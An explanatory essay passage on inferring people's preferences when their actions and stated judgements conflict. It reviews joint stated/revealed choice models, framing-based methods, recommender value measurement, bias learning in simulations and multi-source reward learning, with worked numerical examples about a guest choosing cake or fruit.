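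$$U^{\text{act}} = b \cdot x + a \cdot w + \varepsilon^{\text{act}}, \qquad U^{\text{stated}} = b \cdot x + c \cdot z + \varepsilon^{\text{stated}}$$

(The paper uses different letters for the weights.) Here x contains attributes such as price and travel time, and their weights b are the same in both equations. The terms a·w and c·z contain whatever matters in only one kind of data. For the survey, this includes both biases in people's answers and the appeal of services that don't yet exist. The ε terms are noise. The choice probabilities follow the noisy-choice formula, with a noise parameter of 1 for actual choices and μ for survey answers, so μ is below 1 if the survey is noisier. The researchers choose a, b, c and μ to make all the data as probable as possible, by maximising the sum of the two log-likelihoods:

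$$L(a, b, c, \mu) = L^{\text{act}}(a, b) + L^{\text{stated}}(b, c, \mu)$$

One study used a joint model of actual choices and survey answers to predict how many travellers would switch to the train on a Japanese route if more trains had high-grade carriages. Actual trips couldn't show the effect of the upgrade, so the survey asked bus and car passengers what they would choose if it happened. On business trips, people valued an hour of travel time at about 1,500 yen according to their actual choices, 400 yen according to their survey answers and 560 yen in the joint model. The joint model predicted that increasing the number of high-grade trains from four a day to thirteen would add about 290,000 rail trips a year to the existing 5.4 million.

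The joint model assumes that both signals reflect the same trade-offs between time and money, but the paper's figures cast doubt on this. The log-likelihood is −427.59 for the joint model, and −149.25 and −271.18 for separate models of the two signals. Twice the difference between the joint figure and the sum of the separate ones is 14.3, and the joint model has three fewer parameters, so a standard likelihood-ratio test rejects the shared trade-offs (p ≈ 0.003). The test probably exaggerates the evidence, because it treats several answers from the same person as independent. The survey model also left out rail passengers, so some of the difference may be between groups of people rather than between signals.

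Morikawa and colleagues predict choices with the equation for actual choices, and add only the new service's appeal from the survey. This removes biases in what people say but keeps any in what they do. Applied to Nora, the method could attribute the whole gap to her judgements and predict that she will take the cake. That prediction would help a host decide how much cake to buy, but not whether to offer it to her. *Estimation of switching models from revealed preferences and stated intentions* (1990) similarly found that commuters' stated intentions help predict how they travel, if researchers correct for biases and errors in those statements.

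Méango, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched*, use stated preferences to find out what kind of person someone is. They study how poor health affects whether older Americans stop working. A simple comparison of healthy and unhealthy people could mislead, because those who later fell ill were already less likely to be in work. The researchers therefore compare people who had given the same answers when asked how likely they were to be working in two years if their health was good, and if it was poor. If D is 1 for someone out of work, X is their health and P stands for their earlier answers, the share who would be out of work if everyone had health x is

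$$m(x) = \sum_p \Pr(P = p)\, \mathbb{E}[D \mid X = x, P = p]$$

The answers can be wrong, as long as the same stable traits influence both answers and behaviour, and people with different traits answer differently. The method would fail if people who dislike work tried to look good by giving the same answers as people who enjoy it. It also needs the people who give each set of answers to include some in good health and some in poor health.

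People's answers, taken literally, implied that poor health raises the chance of being out of work by 24.2 percentage points. Their behaviour implied 15.8 points, and the combined method gave 13.8 points, with a standard error of 4.2. The combined estimate is too imprecise to show that the correction made a difference, but it does show that researchers can use people's answers without accepting the exaggeration in them.

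Often the survey answers and the behaviour come from different people, so researchers can't match each person's answers to their actions. In that case, Méango and colleagues calculate upper and lower bounds for m(x). In a simple version, the bounds depend on how much the answers of people with health x differ from everybody's answers. Suppose 31 per cent of people in poor health are out of work, and changing the answers of 10 per cent of them would give the group the same mix of answers as the whole population. Then the share that would be out of work if everyone had poor health is between 21 and 41 per cent. When Méango and colleagues treated the retirement data as unmatched and used gender as the only other information, they estimated that poor health raises the chance of being out of work by about 4 to 23 percentage points.

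These bounds still concern what people would do. If impatience makes people retire too early, the estimates include that impatience. Méango (2023), in *Using Probabilistic Stated Preference Analyses to Understand Actual Choices*, says that stated and actual choices can differ because people misjudge future events or have present bias. The method can't separate the two causes without further assumptions, so it doesn't provide the separation Martin wanted.

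### Methods that try to remove bias

Some methods try to recover what people prefer when their choices are unreliable. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, consider choices that depend on an irrelevant detail, or "frame", such as which option is the default. Suppose 40 per cent of customers let a company use their data when they must opt in to share it, and 65 per cent do when they must opt out to refuse. If the two groups of customers are alike, and no one rejects an option because it is the default, then 40 per cent would agree under either default, 35 per cent would refuse under either, and 25 per cent follow the default.

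Goldin and Reck assume that people who choose consistently reveal their preferences. Of the 75 consistent customers, 40 (53 per cent) prefer to share their data. The preferences of the other 25 are unknown, so the share of all customers who prefer sharing could be from 40 to 65 per cent. To narrow the range, researchers can adjust for observable differences between consistent and inconsistent people. They can also use a factor such as time pressure, which makes people more likely to follow the frame but probably doesn't change what they prefer.

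A researcher could treat acting and judging as two frames. Suppose 80 of 100 guests eat cake, 30 approve of it, and the party can lead people to eat cake but never to refuse it. Then 30 guests both eat cake and approve of it, 20 do neither, and 50 eat cake without approving of it. Martin hoped to recover the preferences of those 50, but the method can't identify them without further assumptions. Their preferences may also differ from those of the consistent guests. In Goldin and Reck's data on workplace pensions, employees who were more sensitive to the default were also more likely to prefer being in the plan.

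Goldin and Reck point out that their central assumption fails when people make the same mistake under every frame. With biases of 0.3 and 0.4, Nora usually picks cake both when she acts and when she judges, so the method would classify her as preferring cake.

*From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2021) presents a method for recommender systems. It treats the value of a post to a user as a hidden variable that influences all of the user's behaviour. The method needs one behaviour with a known connection to value, and on Twitter the paper used clicks on "See less often". The model infers how much likes, replies and other behaviours each indicate value from how they relate to those clicks. This can remove the bias in likes if the clicks are a good guide to value. But if people click the button to silence political opponents, the model will treat that motive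 as part of what they value.

In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) use only action data. They assume that tempting content brings people back to a platform for a short time, while valuable content has a lasting effect. They prove that, under this assumption, enough data on when people return can separate the two, and they test the method on synthetic data. A lasting habit would violate the assumption, because someone might return for months to an app they wish they had never installed.

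Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner. They simulated people moving around small grids, where some squares had rewards or penalties. Some people were impatient, short-sighted or wrong about the risks, and some also made random errors. To get around Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, the researchers assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar situations. They also assumed either that the learner knows the true reward for some tasks or that the person is close to optimal. Under the second of these assumptions, they first trained a neural network to plan well, then adjusted it to fit the person's behaviour. The table shows how much reward the learner could obtain with the reward function it inferred.

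| How the learner models the person | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assumes perfect choices | 67.0% |
| Assumes noisy but otherwise unbiased choices | 79.7% |
| Learns the planner, starting from near-optimal planning | 86.4% |
| Learns the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learns the planner and rewards without either assumption | 2.6% |

The last learner was the best at predicting what people would do in new grids. For example, it predicted 72 per cent of the actions of people who chose perfectly, compared with 64 per cent for the learner that started from near-optimal planning. It found a combination of planner and reward that fitted the behaviour, but the reward was almost useless, so a developer who compared the five learners only on their predictions would have picked the worst one.

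Learning the biases also introduced errors, because the neural network was an imperfect planner. When the simulated people chose perfectly, an exact planning model recovered 98.1 per cent of the maximum reward, compared with 86 to 87 per cent for the two main methods that learned the planner. Shah and colleagues used only simple simulations and action data, so their results don't show how well these methods would work with real people or with a second signal such as approval.

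### Acting when the two signals conflict

*Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) starts with a case much like Nora's. Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. She may say this only to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily but give in to temptation. At least one of the two learners is confident in a conclusion based on a wrong model of her.

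Multiplying the probabilities of the two signals can then produce unwarranted confidence. Suppose that if Alice prefers cake, her actions have a probability of 0.9 and her words 0.001. If she prefers toast, her actions have a probability of 0.0001 and her words 0.9. The products are 0.0009 and 0.00009, so a learner that initially considered both preferences equally likely now assigns a 91 per cent probability to cake. But one of the signals is almost impossible under either preference, so this result depends on the models' tiny probabilities, which are probably wrong.

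Some researchers propose that the learner should become less certain when its sources conflict. In their example, an assistant is booking a flight for Alice, who says she wants the shortest one but has usually picked cheaper ones. The options are $1 for nine hours, $2 for five hours, $6 for two hours and $9 for one hour. If the assistant averages the reward functions learned from her statement and her past choices, giving a dollar and an hour equal weight, it books the $2 flight. If it treats every trade-off between the two as possible, any of the four flights could be best, so it asks her before booking.

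They also want the learner to remain useful. If both sources support the same behaviour, most of the reward functions the learner considers should lead to that behaviour. If the sources conflict, the learner should give both behaviours roughly equal weight. Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, looks for reward functions that would produce behaviour between what the two sources support. In a toy environment, it balanced caution and usefulness well.

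This protects Alice from a confident mistake but doesn't identify which signal is biased. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also recognise that following the sources when they agree causes problems if both are wrong, as when Nora has biases of 0.3 and 0.4.

The methods can now be compared by what happens to bias in people's actions:

| Method | Main assumption | Effect on bias in actions |
|---|---|---|
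| Morikawa and colleagues | Both signals share the same trade-offs | Keeps it; improves forecasts |
| Méango and colleagues | The same traits influence answers and behaviour | Keeps it; improves estimates of cause and effect |
| Krasheninnikov and colleagues | Either source may be wrong | Keeps it; reduces false confidence |
| Goldin and Reck | Consistent choices reveal preferences | Removes it if it varies between frames, but only for consistent people |
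| Milli, Belli and Hardt | One behaviour is a good guide to value | Removes it if that behaviour is unbiased |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Only valuable content has lasting effects | Removes short-lived impulses |
| Shah and colleagues | People plan consistently, and are near-optimal or have some known rewards | Removes some of it in simulations |

### Whether approval reduces the need for labels

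Martin hoped that a second signal would let programmers supply fewer labels. A simple extension of the dessert example shows when it would. Suppose the learner knows the immediate pleasure of each of 100 desserts but not the later harm, and Nora's β is the same for all of them. Her actions give the learner 100 log-odds, but there are 101 unknowns: the 100 harms and β<sub>A</sub>. If a programmer tells it one harm, it can calculate β<sub>A</sub> and then the other 99 harms.

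Adding approval gives it 200 log-odds and only 102 unknowns, but it still needs one label, just as it did without approval, because it could double every cost and halve both values of β without changing any prediction. The second signal does make the estimates more accurate. It also provides a check, since the ratio of the biases should be the same for every dessert.

Approval could reduce the number of labels the learner needs if the strength of Nora's bias varies across desserts. With only her actions, the learner might need a separate label for every dessert, but with both signals it can group the desserts by the ratio β<sub>A</sub>/β<sub>J</sub>. If the ratio is 1/3 for 60 of them, 3/4 for 30 and 1 for the other 10, three labels might be enough, one for each group.

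This works only if desserts with the same ratio have the same biases, and they may not. Biases of 0.1 and 0.3 have the same ratio as 0.3 and 0.9, and a ratio of 1 could mean either no bias or equal bias in both signals. Grouping by ratio could therefore produce the problem in Armstrong's pessimistic scenario, where the learner applies a label to cases that only look similar.

Shah and colleagues' simulations suggest that labels matter most for the kind of bias Martin had in mind. The learner with labels was given the true rewards for 7,000 of its 8,000 tasks, and on average it did only about 3 percentage points better than the learner that assumed near-optimal planning. The gap was much larger for simulated people who were both impatient and noisy, and who regularly gave in to temptation. For them, the learner with labels obtained 98 to 99 per cent of the maximum reward, while the other obtained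 76 to 77 per cent.

Martin's hope is therefore reasonable, but the saving depends on how bias varies across decisions. Assuming that approval is unbiased would save far more, because it could replace every label in the example, but if the assumption were wrong, the error would spread to every dessert.

### Preferences that differ between the signals

The argument also fails if Nora's preferences change between acting and judging. Hunger explained her responses to cake and fruit as well as impatience did, but her responses to other desserts can help distinguish the two explanations. Suppose a pudding gives her 3 units more immediate pleasure than fruit but causes 6 units of harm later. With a bias of 0.3 when she acts and 0.9 when she judges, her log-odds for pudding are 1.2 and −2.4 respectively.

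If the cause is hunger instead, and hunger adds the same amount to her enjoyment of both rich desserts, the gap between acting and judging should be 5.4 for pudding, as it is for cake. Judgements of −2.4 would then go with log-odds of 3.0 when she acts, so she would choose pudding over fruit 95 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent if the cause is impatience. Recording how hungry she is would be a further check.

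No choice of desserts can distinguish impatience from the last explanation in the earlier table, that Nora really cares less about the discomfort while she is at the party, because multiplying a discomfort of 8.1 by 1/3 gives the same predictions as a discomfort of 2.7. If the lower weight she gives the discomfort at the party is a bias, the host should serve fruit there. If it is a change of preference, the host should serve cake. Experiments that show people their inconsistencies or let them restrict their future choices provide some evidence about which description people would accept. Using that evidence to decide what Nora prefers still requires a normative assumption.

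A learner can act without settling the question. Suppose it considers only two possibilities. If Nora's preferences change, cake is worth 1.3 more than fruit to her at the party, and if she is biased and her judgement is right, cake is worth 4.1 less. With a probability q that her preferences change, cake is the better choice on average when

$$1.3q > 4.1(1 - q), \quad \text{or} \quad q > \frac{4.1}{5.4} \approx 0.76$$

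The learner should therefore serve fruit unless it is at least 76 per cent sure that her preferences change. This calculation treats a unit of value at the party as equal to a unit at breakfast, which is another normative assumption.
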